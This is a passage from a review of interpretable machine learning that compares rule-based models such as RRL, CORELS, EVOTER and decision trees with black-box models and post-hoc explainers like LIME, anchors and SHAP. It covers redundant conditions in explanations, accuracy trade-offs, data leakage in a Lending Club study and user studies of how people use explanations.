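In an RRL, the last layer adds up the weights of all the rules that fire, so the reason for a decision is a sum. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a total of 2 or more, and four rules fire for an applicant, with weights of +2, +1, +1 and −1, for a total of 3. Removing either +1 rule leaves 2, so the lender still refuses, but removing both leaves 1, so the lender accepts. Testing the rules one at a time would therefore suggest that neither +1 rule mattered, the same mistake that hid the high debt in the earlier lender example. Listing every rule that counted against the applicant avoids this mistake but doesn't show which changes would be enough to reverse the refusal.

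Chen and colleagues take this approach with their Lending Club model, which sorts its rules into three groups covering the loan, the borrower's credit history, and "soft" information such as income and home ownership. Each group produces a score, and a final layer combines the scores with weights of 6.92, −0.70 and 1.04. To explain a refusal, they look up the rules that fired and show the applicant those with a weight above 0.5, which they read as counting against the borrower.

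The group weights complicate this reading. A loan rule affects the result much more than a soft-information rule of similar weight. The negative weight on credit history may even reverse a rule's meaning. Chen and colleagues treat "credit grade A", with a weight of 0.45, as favourable to the borrower. But if that rule lowers the history score, multiplying the score by −0.70 raises the predicted risk of default. A reader has to trace a rule through to the final decision to know whether it raises or lowers that risk.

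In some of the rule sets that Shahrzad and colleagues evolved, the firing rule with the strongest coefficient determines the output, so no sum is needed. Much as in a rule list, the reason for an output then includes the unstated condition that no stronger rule fired.

### Conditions that a decision didn't need

Even a tree, the easiest rule model to read, often gives more conditions than a decision needs. An example is the three-feature tree of Izza and colleagues, in which one rule had a precision of 15/16. Features 1 and 2 have four possible values each, and feature 3 has two. For each of features 1 and 2, the tree separates one value from the other three.

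| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Output | Inputs on this path when feature 3 is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| special | special | not tested | 0 | 1 |
| special | other | not tested | 1 | 3 |
| other | special | not tested | 1 | 3 |
| other | other | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| other | other | not 2 | 0 | 0 |

The case (4, 4, 2) has no special values, so it follows the path that tests all three features and gets the output 1. A sufficient reason has to rule out both paths that end in 0. Only feature 3 rules out the bottom path, while either feature 1 or feature 2 rules out the top one. Features 1 and 3 together are therefore a sufficient reason, and so are features 2 and 3. Feature 3 alone leaves the top path open, which explains the one exception in 16.

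For any decision tree, a program can find a reason with no superfluous conditions in polynomial time by trying to drop conditions one at a time, as described earlier for abductive explanations. Finding the smallest reason is NP-hard, because each path to a different prediction can often be ruled out by any of several features, and the program must find the smallest set of features that rules out all of these paths.

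Better training can't always prevent redundancy. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. A tree has to test the signs one at a time, so an applicant who has only the last sign tested follows a path of nine "no" answers and one "yes", although that one sign is enough for a refusal. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) that every tree for such a policy has a path like this. A rule set could express the same policy as ten rules with one condition each.

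The lender's four-outcome tree has no redundant conditions, but the paper proves that only a very restricted class of functions has trees like that. In published trees from programs that search for optimal ones, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained redundant conditions. In one of them, trained on the game of tic-tac-toe, two of the five conditions on a path were enough to determine the decision. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev found a similar problem in a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, where at least 10 of the 19 questions on one path to a diagnosis are unnecessary.

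### Do transparent models need explaining?

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that transparent models must also be explained, by programs that compute non-redundant reasons. Marques-Silva calls it a myth that some models are interpretable by nature, although the argument against this belief equates interpretability with short explanations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) takes the opposite view that nobody needs LIME or SHAP for an interpretable model, because the model already shows which variables it uses and how.

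These positions conflict less than they seem to. The programs that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev recommend compute a reason from the rules themselves, not from samples of the model's output, so they add no approximation. Rudin objects to explanations that may misdescribe the model, but a path with redundant conditions is accurate, though longer than some readers need.

With access to the lender's tree, a program can also restrict its reasons to features on the applicant's path, as Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva propose. Both "late payment AND high debt" and "late payment AND new job" guarantee a refusal, but the program then returns only the first, because the path doesn't test for a new job. It can also report a range from the path, such as "income below 20,000", instead of the applicant's exact income, so the reason applies to more people.

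But shortening a reason can make it less faithful to the computation. The reason "features 1 and 3" for the case (4, 4, 2) leaves out feature 2, which the tree tested. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev hold that the person using a prediction is generally not interested in the model's internal details. That is reasonable for an applicant who wants to know what was enough for a refusal, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model tests sex or race needs the full path.

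### When a rule model is too big to read

A reason with no redundant conditions can still be too long. Izza and colleagues use the psychologist George Miller's 1956 figure of seven items, plus or minus two, as a rough limit on what people can grasp. They explained 500 predictions of a tree that classifies emails, and 254 of them needed more than seven conditions even after redundant ones were removed. For those 254 emails, the average path had 11.1 conditions and the average exact explanation had 10.0. Requiring a precision of only 95% reduced the average to 5.1 conditions, and requiring 90% reduced it to 3.1. Like an anchor, such a reason has exceptions, but its precision is exact if every possible input is equally likely.

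Limiting a tree's depth limits the length of the reasons for its decisions. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) calls a model interpretable if every decision has both a short sufficient reason and a short list of changes that would reverse it. Among commonly used models, only trees with a small maximum depth guarantee both. Rule lists don't, because a reason may have to include conditions from many earlier rules.

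Someone who wants to understand the whole model needs a tighter limit on its size. A tree of depth four can have 16 paths, which a person could read in a few minutes, but a tree of depth eight can have 256. There is no agreed size at which a rule model stops being readable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) questions whether any type of model is inherently interpretable, and *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) quotes Lipton's warning about "unwieldy rule lists".

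The form of the conditions matters as well as their number. One of the rule sets that Shahrzad and colleagues evolved for heart-failure patients has 46 rules and a default. Several of the rules include the condition "0.46 × smoking ≤ 0.50 × diabetes". Since both features are either 0 or 1, this excludes only smokers without diabetes, but few readers would see that at a glance. Many of the 46 rules are redundant, and the researchers reduce the set using counts of how often each rule applies.

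Experts can misread such conditions too. Shahrzad and colleagues asked a medical expert to rewrite another rule set, which recommends diabetes treatments, in plain English. One rule applies if "age 60 to 70" is at least 1.2 times "age 10 to 20", where each age group is again 0 or 1. The expert's version reads "any age except 60 to 70", but the condition holds for everyone except patients aged 10 to 20.

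Simple conditions can also hide a simple rule. If a lender refuses people whose debt exceeds their income, but uses a tree with fixed cut-offs, an applicant might be told that the reason was "income below 32,000 and debt above 31,500". *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) describes such conditions as no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network. That goes too far for a single decision, because the applicant still learns conditions that were enough for the refusal. But neither the applicant nor the lender could easily tell from the tree that the general rule is to refuse people whose debt exceeds their income.

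### Finding and editing a bad rule

Reading the rules can reveal faults that an accuracy figure doesn't show. Chen and colleagues noticed that their Lending Club model has a rule for applicants with unverified information. Its weight is 0.49, just below 0.5, which they read as counting slightly in the applicant's favour. They considered this contrary to common sense and a reason to check the training data. They didn't report editing the rule.

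The rule may nevertheless describe the data correctly. If the platform mainly verified people who already looked risky, unverified borrowers would repay more often, but not because the platform had skipped the check. A rule shows how the model uses a feature, not what causes people to default. Removing the late payment from the applicant's record would change the lender's decision, but it wouldn't necessarily make the applicant more likely to repay.

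In the mid-1990s, Cooper and colleagues trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and a rule model learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. These patients did survive more often, because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. Doctors could recognize the problem because the rule was readable.

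Shahrzad and colleagues found that one of their diabetes rules, which recommends insulin, excludes Asian patients. They consider race medically relevant in this case, but point out that in other applications such a condition could come from biased data, and that developers could then edit it out. An auditor has to check the rules that the model runs, because the plain-English version of this rule misses another condition on race. That version gives the condition as "was admitted in emergency", but the condition in the model is "0.03 × Hispanic ≤ 0.76 × emergency admission". Patients who are not Hispanic always meet it, while Hispanic patients meet it only if they came through the emergency room.

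Editing has side effects, and Shahrzad and colleagues propose editing but do not test an edited rule set. Suppose the lender deleted the line "ELSE IF high debt THEN accept" from its four-line list. The lender would then refuse people with high debt, a new job and no late payment, because they would reach the new-job line. In a list this short, the edit would be easy to make and its effects easy to trace. If the model added up many weighted rules, the developer would have to test the edited version on data again.

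### Legal duties to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to a statement of the specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Neither text mentions post-hoc explainers. Shahrzad and colleagues advise developers to ask whether interpreting the model's behaviour is enough or the model itself must be transparent, and to consider transparent models where regulations require explanations, as in finance, insurance and healthcare. A lender that took its reasons from LIME could tell the applicant with all three traits that the new job counted against the application and leave out the high debt. If the lender took its reasons from its own rules, it could give the late payment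 and the high debt.

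## What the rule model costs in accuracy

If a lender's rules predict repayment less accurately than a black box would, the lender will turn away more good borrowers and accept more bad ones. The measured loss of accuracy ranges from none to most of the black box's accuracy, depending on the kind of rule model, the data and how fairly researchers ran the comparison.

### What a fair comparison needs

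Researchers should train both models on the same records and features, and tune the black box as carefully as the rule model. They should also test both on several splits of the data, because a small difference on one split may be luck.

Two versions of the RRL experiments show how much tuning matters. In 2021, Wang and colleagues reported a score of 80.7 for RRL on census income data and 63.6 for a support vector machine, one of the black boxes they tested. For the 2023 version, they normalized the support vector machine's inputs and tried a wider range of settings, and its score rose to 79.0. RRL's score stayed about the same, so its lead shrank from 17 points to 1.4.

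These are F1 scores. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its cases that a model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right. Wang and colleagues average the scores over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Accuracy can be misleading when classes are uneven. If 80% of borrowers repay, a model that accepts everyone is 80% accurate but identifies no defaulters. A third measure, AUC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

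A comparison also needs to report the rule model's size. With a weak penalty on complexity, an RRL gains many rules with small weights, which make it more accurate but harder to read.

### The Lending Club result and the last payment

Chen and colleagues tested their rule network on a random sample of 100,000 Lending Club loans and averaged the results over five splits.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
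|---|---|---|---|
| Rule network | 0.865 | 0.655 | 0.923 |
| Single decision tree (CART) | 0.822 | 0.570 | 0.731 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.871 | 0.665 | 0.930 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.865 | 0.656 | 0.926 |
| Random forest | 0.864 | 0.646 | 0.924 |

LightGBM classified six more loans in every thousand correctly than the rule network did. Chen and colleagues tried several sizes and learning rates for their own model but left LightGBM and the single tree at default settings. Tuning might have widened LightGBM's lead. It would probably also have helped the single tree, which by default keeps splitting until nearly every leaf contains only one class. Such a tree gives almost every applicant a risk of 0 or 1, so it ranks them poorly, which lowers its AUC. Chen and colleagues print six rules as examples but don't report how many the network has.

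A more serious flaw is that all five models use the amount of the borrower's last payment, which a lender cannot know when someone applies. One printed rule counts in a borrower's favour if, among other things, the last payment is at least 8.0 on the model's scale. The cut-offs look like natural logarithms of dollar amounts, which would make 8.0 about $3,000, far more than a usual monthly instalment. Someone who makes a payment that large is probably paying off the rest of the loan. The feature therefore partly records the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

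The models were still compared on the same data, but their scores don't show how they would compare on the information available at application. A feature that reveals much of the answer can make very different models score similarly.

The printed rules make the flaw easy to find only for a reader who knows how the data were produced. Chen and colleagues noticed a rule linking small last payments to default and presented it as possible new knowledge for experts.

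### Rule networks and boosted trees on fourteen data sets

The 2023 comparison by Wang and colleagues is broader and fairer. They tuned all the models on validation data and averaged F1 scores over five splits. The last column of the table gives the highest score among eight black boxes, including XGBoost, LightGBM, random forests and several neural networks.

| Data | CORELS | CART | RRL | XGBoost | Best black box |
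|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | 81.2 | 81.0 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.8 |
| Census income | 70.6 | 77.1 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| Bank marketing | 66.9 | 71.4 | 77.2 | 74.7 | 77.0 |
| Banknotes | 98.5 | 97.9 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Chess endgames | 24.9 | 79.2 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Connect-4 | 51.7 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 72.9 |
| Letters | 61.1 | 87.6 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 97.2 |
| Telescope signals | 77.4 | 81.2 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
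| Tic-tac-toe | 98.9 | 94.2 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Wine | 97.4 | 94.4 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 98.4 |
| Physical activity | 51.6 | 93.4 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Dota 2 games | 46.2 | 51.9 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 59.7 |
| Facebook pages | 34.9 | 81.5 | 90.1 | 88.9 | 89.4 |
| Clothing images | 38.1 | 79.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 90.1 |

RRL had the best average rank of all the models tested, 2.5 against 3.5 for XGBoost. It scored higher than XGBoost on eight data sets and was never more than half a point behind on the others. The best of the eight black boxes never led RRL by much more than one point. RRL did less well on plain accuracy, which Wang and colleagues reported for 13 of these data sets in 2021. XGBoost was ahead on seven of them, with a lead of 3.4 points on the chess endgames. Wang and colleagues conclude that RRL is not significantly more accurate than XGBoost or LightGBM.

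It is harder to tell how readable the winning models were, because Wang and colleagues plot size as the number of connections in the network and don't give rule counts. A layer could have up to 2,048 units. They print one complete model, which predicts whether patients with mild memory and thinking problems will develop Alzheimer's disease. It has six rules, each with one to three conditions, and an F1 score of 87, slightly above RRL's five-split average for that data. A doctor could read it in a minute, and on this problem using rules did not visibly reduce accuracy.

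At the other extreme, the average rule in the 2021 version had 38 conditions for the Facebook pages and 35 for the clothing images. RRL matched the black boxes' accuracy on both datasets, but few people could follow its reasons.

CORELS, which produces short lists, did much worse, trailing XGBoost by 10 points on census income and by 35 on letters. Some of this gap comes from having to cut numbers into ranges and from the problems chosen, since a list that recognizes 26 letters needs at least one line for each. Wang and colleagues also stopped its search after at most 10 million lists, fewer than it needed for the Florida data, so some of its lists may not have been the best available.

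### Results for short models

Short rule lists can do well on some problems. Rudin's main example is the rearrest list, which uses three features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that the two have similar rates of true and false positives on the Florida data. This is good evidence that COMPAS's extra factors added little accuracy there, but weaker evidence that rules in general are as accurate as black boxes. CORELS learned the list from the Florida records, whereas COMPAS was an existing product and not necessarily the best black box that someone could train.

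Pasquato, Trevisan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes*, trained both kinds of model on the same data and found that the rule model was less accurate. They used 1,298 computer simulations of star clusters to learn which clusters contain a black hole of at least 100 solar masses. They trained XGBoost with 1,000 small trees and explained its predictions with anchors. For the rule model they used CORELS, which returned one rule with four conditions: the cluster must be compact, bright enough, and old relative to the time its stars take to settle, and it must have a large core for its size.

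On test data, 89% of the clusters the rule flagged contained such a black hole, but the rule found only 46% of the clusters that did. Pasquato and colleagues conclude that the rule loses some performance compared with XGBoost. It also gives only a yes or no, while XGBoost's scores let astronomers decide how many clusters to flag. The loss is tolerable for their purpose. False alarms waste telescope time, but missing a black hole matters little because confirming even one would be a major discovery.

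The rule is also easier to understand than the anchors. CORELS found the same rule in four of five splits, and each condition in the rule has a physical interpretation. For example, black holes pair up with other objects near the centre, and the energy these pairs release makes the core swell. The anchors for XGBoost often needed many features. One used all six and covered only 1.9% of the data.

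Shahrzad and colleagues report that the short rule sets EVOTER evolves lose hardly any accuracy. They compared these rule sets with other transparent methods and with random forests, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

| Data | EVOTER: accuracy | Conditions | Decision tree: accuracy | Questions | Random forest: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 0.99 | 5 | 1.00 | 50 | 1.00 |
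| Breast cancer | 0.98 | 5 | 0.98 | 127 | 0.99 |
| Activity, summary features | 0.96 | 35 | 0.96 | 262,143 | 0.97 |
| Activity, time series | 0.93 | 61 | 0.92 | 2,097,151 | 0.94 |

The accuracies are close, but the largest reported tree sizes cannot be the actual number of questions in the trees. The activity tasks had about 7,200 training records, and a tree has no records left to separate after at most that many questions. The reported sizes equal 2¹⁸ − 1 and 2²¹ − 1, which are the sizes of trees with every branch filled to 18 or 21 levels. The actual trees must have been far smaller, though possibly still much larger than EVOTER's rule sets.

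Comparing models by their number of conditions also favours EVOTER, because each of its conditions can express more. For balancing a pole on a cart, it evolved a model with a single condition, "0.11 × velocity³ < 0.87 × angle", which a decision tree with four levels of questions matches only roughly.

Shahrzad and colleagues also evolved rule sets and neural networks to recommend treatments. For heart failure, the predicted death rate was 10.8% with the best rule sets and 10.7% with the best networks, averaged over ten runs. Pruning reduced the 46-rule set described earlier to 28 rules and a default, and about four rules fired for each patient. For diabetes, the networks did slightly better on both goals, and the differences were statistically significant. But no patient received these treatments. Another model predicted the outcomes, and its predictions for heart failure had a correlation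 of only 0.33 with actual outcomes. The heart failure networks had only 16 hidden units, so the study compares rules with a small black box.

### Why a simple model may be nearly as good

Rudin and others offer an explanation for such small losses in accuracy. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. The models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest are called the Rashomon set. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that if this set contains many models, some are likely to have other desirable properties, such as simplicity or fairness.

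*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) restates the argument geometrically. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, and that the Rashomon set is filled with non-overlapping balls of radius δ. Each ball then contains a simple model, which is good because the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set. There are therefore at least as many good simple models as balls, and a larger Rashomon set has room for more balls.

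Noise in the outcomes helps to make the set large. Suppose the lender's policy is the best possible one, but repayment is so unpredictable that the policy is right for only 55% of each of the eight kinds of applicant. If all kinds are equally common, its accuracy is 55%. The simpler policy "refuse if late payment" makes the opposite decision for two of the eight kinds and is right for 45% of those people. Its overall accuracy is

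(6 × 55% + 2 × 45%) / 8 = 52.5%

Switching to a rule with one condition would lower the lender's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Of the 256 possible policies, 37 are at least as accurate as that rule. If repayment were perfectly predictable, the same switch would lower accuracy by 25 points, and every policy except the most accurate one would lose at least 12.5.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) extends this reasoning to how people choose models. When data are noisy, a flexible model more easily fits accidents in the training set, so an analyst who tests on separate data tends to move to a simpler class of models. Good models make up a larger share of a simpler class, because the number of bad models grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones as a class expands. The analyst may then find an even simpler model that performs as well.

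The argument also explains why replacing a black box can be easier than explaining it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that an explainer has to match a model that someone has already selected, and that model's outputs contain no noise. The rule "refuse if late payment" differs from the lender's policy for a quarter of applicants, which is a large error for a surrogate. But the rule is only 2.5 points worse at predicting repayment in the noisy example.

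The conclusion depends on the problem being noisy enough to have many good models, and on simple models being able to approximate complex ones closely. Loans and rearrests plausibly meet the noise condition, since nobody can foresee who will lose a job. Noise isn't always necessary, because almost any method does well on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little noise. But the conclusion relies heavily on the approximation condition, which a company can't assume. If repayment depends on the ratio of debt to income, for example, a few fixed cut-offs may approximate it poorly. The company still has to train a rule model and measure its accuracy.

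### Pretrained models for tables

Most of the comparisons above use boosted trees as the strongest black box for tables, which is now out of date. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on many tables. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the remaining rows without further training. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), the developers' own paper, reports that a single pass of the model outperformed boosted trees they had tuned for an hour, on an internal benchmark of more than 100 uses in fields such as finance and healthcare.

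Other comparisons also find a gain, usually moderate. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN's average score over 49 data sets was 0.854, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical accuracy gain from pretrained models at two to four percentage points. The most relevant result for a lender is in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), where the newer TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost, the strongest conventional model, on 13 of 14 loan-default data sets.

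Pretrained models don't always beat boosted trees. On the eight medical data sets in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 was slightly ahead of boosted trees on four and behind on the other four. The largest gaps favored the trees. TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 against XGBoost's 0.819 on the hospital records in MIMIC, and 0.759 against 0.792 on the intensive-care records in eICU.

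If RRL still roughly ties with boosted trees, it would be a few points behind the best pretrained models on many tables. That estimate combines results from different data sets, so a company would learn more from a direct test on its own data. For a large lender, two points of accuracy may be worth a lot of money.

Pretrained models can also help build rule models. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules* (2026) uses them to propose combinations of conditions, from which CORELS or a rule classifier called CBA selects. On small tables, this gave better predictions than the usual way of mining conditions, with only a concise set of rules. The black box is used in training, but the selected rules make the decisions.

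### Text and images

Rules work less well on text and images because a single word or pixel means little alone. Even developers of rule models largely agree with Ribeiro and colleagues that rules are a poor fit for such data. Shahrzad and colleagues write that deep learning is often preferable for large collections of text, sound, images and video. Wang and colleagues note that RRL has to turn an image into one long row of pixels, which can lose information about their positions.

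RRL scored 89.6 on clothing images, half a point below the best black box, but that comparison did not include a convolutional network, the type designed to use the arrangement of pixels. The result shows only that RRL can be about as accurate as other methods that treat an image as a table. When Wang and colleagues drew the ten most important rules for each class as a picture, they could see that the model distinguished T-shirts from pullovers by the sleeves, and sneakers from ankle boots by the heel.

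Language models have made rules more practical for text. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) describes CLIPPER, a system in which a language model writes rules as program code and a procedure based on older rule-learning methods scores them and combines them into a classifier. Because the classifier is code, a reader can check exactly why it gave an answer. CLIPPER matched or beat SLIPPER, a conventional rule learner, on tables and outperformed it by large margins on text. The comparison doesn't measure how far rules for text still trail a black box.

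Another approach also uses the language model to judge each text. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) describes features written as plain-language statements. A language model checks each statement against the text, and a simple classifier combines the answers. A lender could use the feature "the applicant describes a stable source of income" in a readable rule. The applicant would learn which statement counted, but the language model's judgment of whether the applicant's letter matched it would remain a black box.

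## What people get right with explanations and with transparent models

People use a model's reasons for three different tasks. An applicant who wants to know whether paying off a debt would get the loan approved has to predict the model's output. A loan officer who sees the output before approving or refusing a loan has to make a good decision. The officer also has to notice when the model is wrong, which takes knowledge of borrowers as well as of the model. Someone can be good at one task and bad at another. For example, a person who can predict all of a model's outputs, including its mistakes, may still go along with those mistakes.

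### Predicting a black box from its explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students saw a model's predictions for ten cases from a table, then predicted its output for ten new cases. They did this again after seeing one explanation, and again after two. They also predicted how a system would answer 20 questions about a picture, before and after seeing explanations. The researchers told them to answer only if very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

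In the table, precision is the share of the students' answers that matched the model's output. The fifth column shows roughly the share of all cases they predicted correctly, which is precision multiplied by the share of cases they answered.

| Data | Explanations seen | Precision | Cases answered | Correct, of all cases | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 44% | 29.8 |
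| Income | one LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 61% | 28.5 |
| Income | one anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 43% | 13.0 |
| Income | two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 71% | 37.8 |
| Income | two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 54% | 10.5 |
| Re-arrest | none | 83.1% | 63.5% | 53% | 35.7 |
| Re-arrest | one LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 54% | 24.6 |
| Re-arrest | one anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 24% | 14.4 |
| Re-arrest | two LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 46% | 24.4 |
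| Re-arrest | two anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 43% | 19.2 |
| First picture | none | 61.5% | 39.8% | 24% | 18.7 |
| First picture | LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 41% | 8.6 |
| First picture | anchor | 93.0% | 31.9% | 30% | 5.4 |
| Second picture | none | 68.4% | 30.8% | 21% | 13.9 |
| Second picture | LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 41% | 11.1 |
| Second picture | anchor | 98.9% | 27.3% | 27% | 3.7 |

After seeing one anchor on the income data, the students gave only right answers, but they answered fewer than half of the questions. They predicted about as many cases correctly as they had without an explanation. The anchor helped by preventing wrong answers, which they had given in about 36% of cases without an explanation. After seeing one LIME explanation, they predicted more cases correctly but were wrong in about 28%.

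The students who saw LIME got more cases right overall in all six comparisons, while those who saw anchors were faster in all six and usually more precise. Anchors are therefore better when people can decline to answer and a wrong guess would do serious harm. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors to LIME.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) removed the "I don't know" option so that an explanation could not score well by covering only a few cases. They also chose cases so that the model was right on exactly half of them, which kept a student who knew the subject from scoring well by guessing the true answer without understanding the model.

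The study's 32 undergraduates completed 39 tests on film reviews or income data and gave 2,166 answers. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case and its output and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one.

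On the income data, the students were right 70.7% of the time before they saw explanations. LIME raised this by 11.3 percentage points. Anchors raised it by 5.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3.6 to 13.6, so the true effect could be zero. On the film reviews, the students were right 62.7% of the time before they saw explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 point and anchors by 1.7, but neither gain was statistically significant.

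LIME's gain on the income data is only moderate evidence. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and report 20 comparisons. Two were significant at the 5% level, when one would be expected by chance alone. The other significant result, besides LIME's, was a 9.5-point gain in the counterfactual test for a model that explains its output by showing a similar known case. The results also don't establish that LIME is better than anchors, because the gap between the two is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

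Anchors are at a disadvantage when people have to give an answer, because an anchor gives no information about inputs it doesn't cover. In one example, the model rated the film review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". An edit replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others, and the model rated the result negative. The anchor didn't cover the edited review, so it couldn't help students predict the new rating. Students in the earlier study could answer "I don't know", but the students here had to guess, and only 7 of 13 answers were right across all the methods.

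Asking people whether an explanation is good is a poor substitute for these tests. Hase and Bansal's students rated each explanation from 1 to 7, and the ratings did not reliably predict whether the students would answer correctly. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The students' preference for anchors in the earlier study is therefore weak evidence that anchors helped them understand the model.

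The best format also depends on the data and on whether people can see the explanation while they use it. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people a small decision tree, a linear formula or a mixture of the two as a surrogate for a neural network. The tree and the formula each agreed with the network on 90% of the cases shown. With the explanation in view, people correctly predicted the network's output for mushrooms 78.7% of the time with the tree and 65.6% with the formula. For wines with the explanation hidden, they were correct 63.9% of the time with the tree and 72.3% with the formula.

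People who had learned the tree did much worse on both data sets when they could no longer see it, while those who had learned the formula did about as well from memory. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that rules are harder to recall than to read. All the participants had passed a comprehension test that another 300 recruits failed, so the general public might do worse with either format.

### Predicting a transparent model

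In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can predict a transparent model, whose workings they can see, more easily than a black box. The participants were 168 people who worked in education and 168 in real estate. The models predicted whether a student would fail or whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one transparent model, either a decision tree shown as a diagram or a linear regression shown as a formula, and one random forest, with or without SHAP values. For every model, they also saw how important each feature was overall.

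The participants predicted the output about equally well with the transparent models and the random forests. They did best with a random forest in both domains, without SHAP in education and with SHAP in housing. They rated the transparent models more confusing, and Bell and colleagues suggest that the diagrams and formulas gave people too much information. But each participant made only one prediction per model, so a modest advantage for either kind of model could have gone undetected.

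Participants also had to name the feature that mattered most to the model overall, and they did worst with the tree. Many chose the feature at the top of the diagram, even when they had seen that another feature had the highest importance score. The wording of the question may explain some of these errors, since Bell and colleagues report that some participants thought it was about the individual case they were looking at. The way importance is scored may also contribute. A common score for trees adds up how much each split on a feature helps to separate the outcomes. In the lender's four-outcome tree, this score is zero for debt even though every path tests it, so someone who named debt would be marked wrong.

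A much larger study did find that people could more easily predict the output of a simple transparent model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. In the first three, the model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its coefficients or only its output. The predicted prices were the same in almost every case, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

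The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. In the first two experiments, people who could see this formula predicted the model's price more accurately than anyone else. But people who saw all eight coefficients were the least accurate, behind even those who saw none.

### Deciding with the model's help

Seeing a prediction can improve a decision even without an explanation, so researchers who want to measure what the explanation adds need a comparison group that sees the prediction without one. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) included such a group. Its 300 online participants each judged 50 individuals, deciding either whether they had a high income, using census data, or whether they had reoffended within two years, using COMPAS data. One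 group saw only the individual's details, another also saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an anchor.

On the income data, people who saw the prediction made more accurate decisions than those who did not, but adding an anchor made no significant difference. On the COMPAS data, neither the prediction nor the anchor significantly improved accuracy. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, they could have wrongly credited the explanations with the improvement on the income data. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could detect a medium-sized effect but might have missed a small one.

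One reason for the result may be that an anchor describes the model and not the world, so a precision of 98% doesn't mean the prediction is right 98% of the time. In this experiment the AI was right about 84% of the time on the income data and 69% on the COMPAS data. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw its predictions were more accurate than it was, and most of the others would have done better by following it.

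In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) compared more kinds of explanation. Their 288 participants each accepted or rejected eight loan applications, with no AI, with a random forest's prediction alone, or with the prediction and one of four explanations: SHAP values, an anchor, similar applications or counterfactuals. SHAP did not lead to the most accurate decisions, contrary to Cau and Spano's expectation. Counterfactuals, which show changes that would reverse the prediction, improved overall accuracy, although people found them less understandable.

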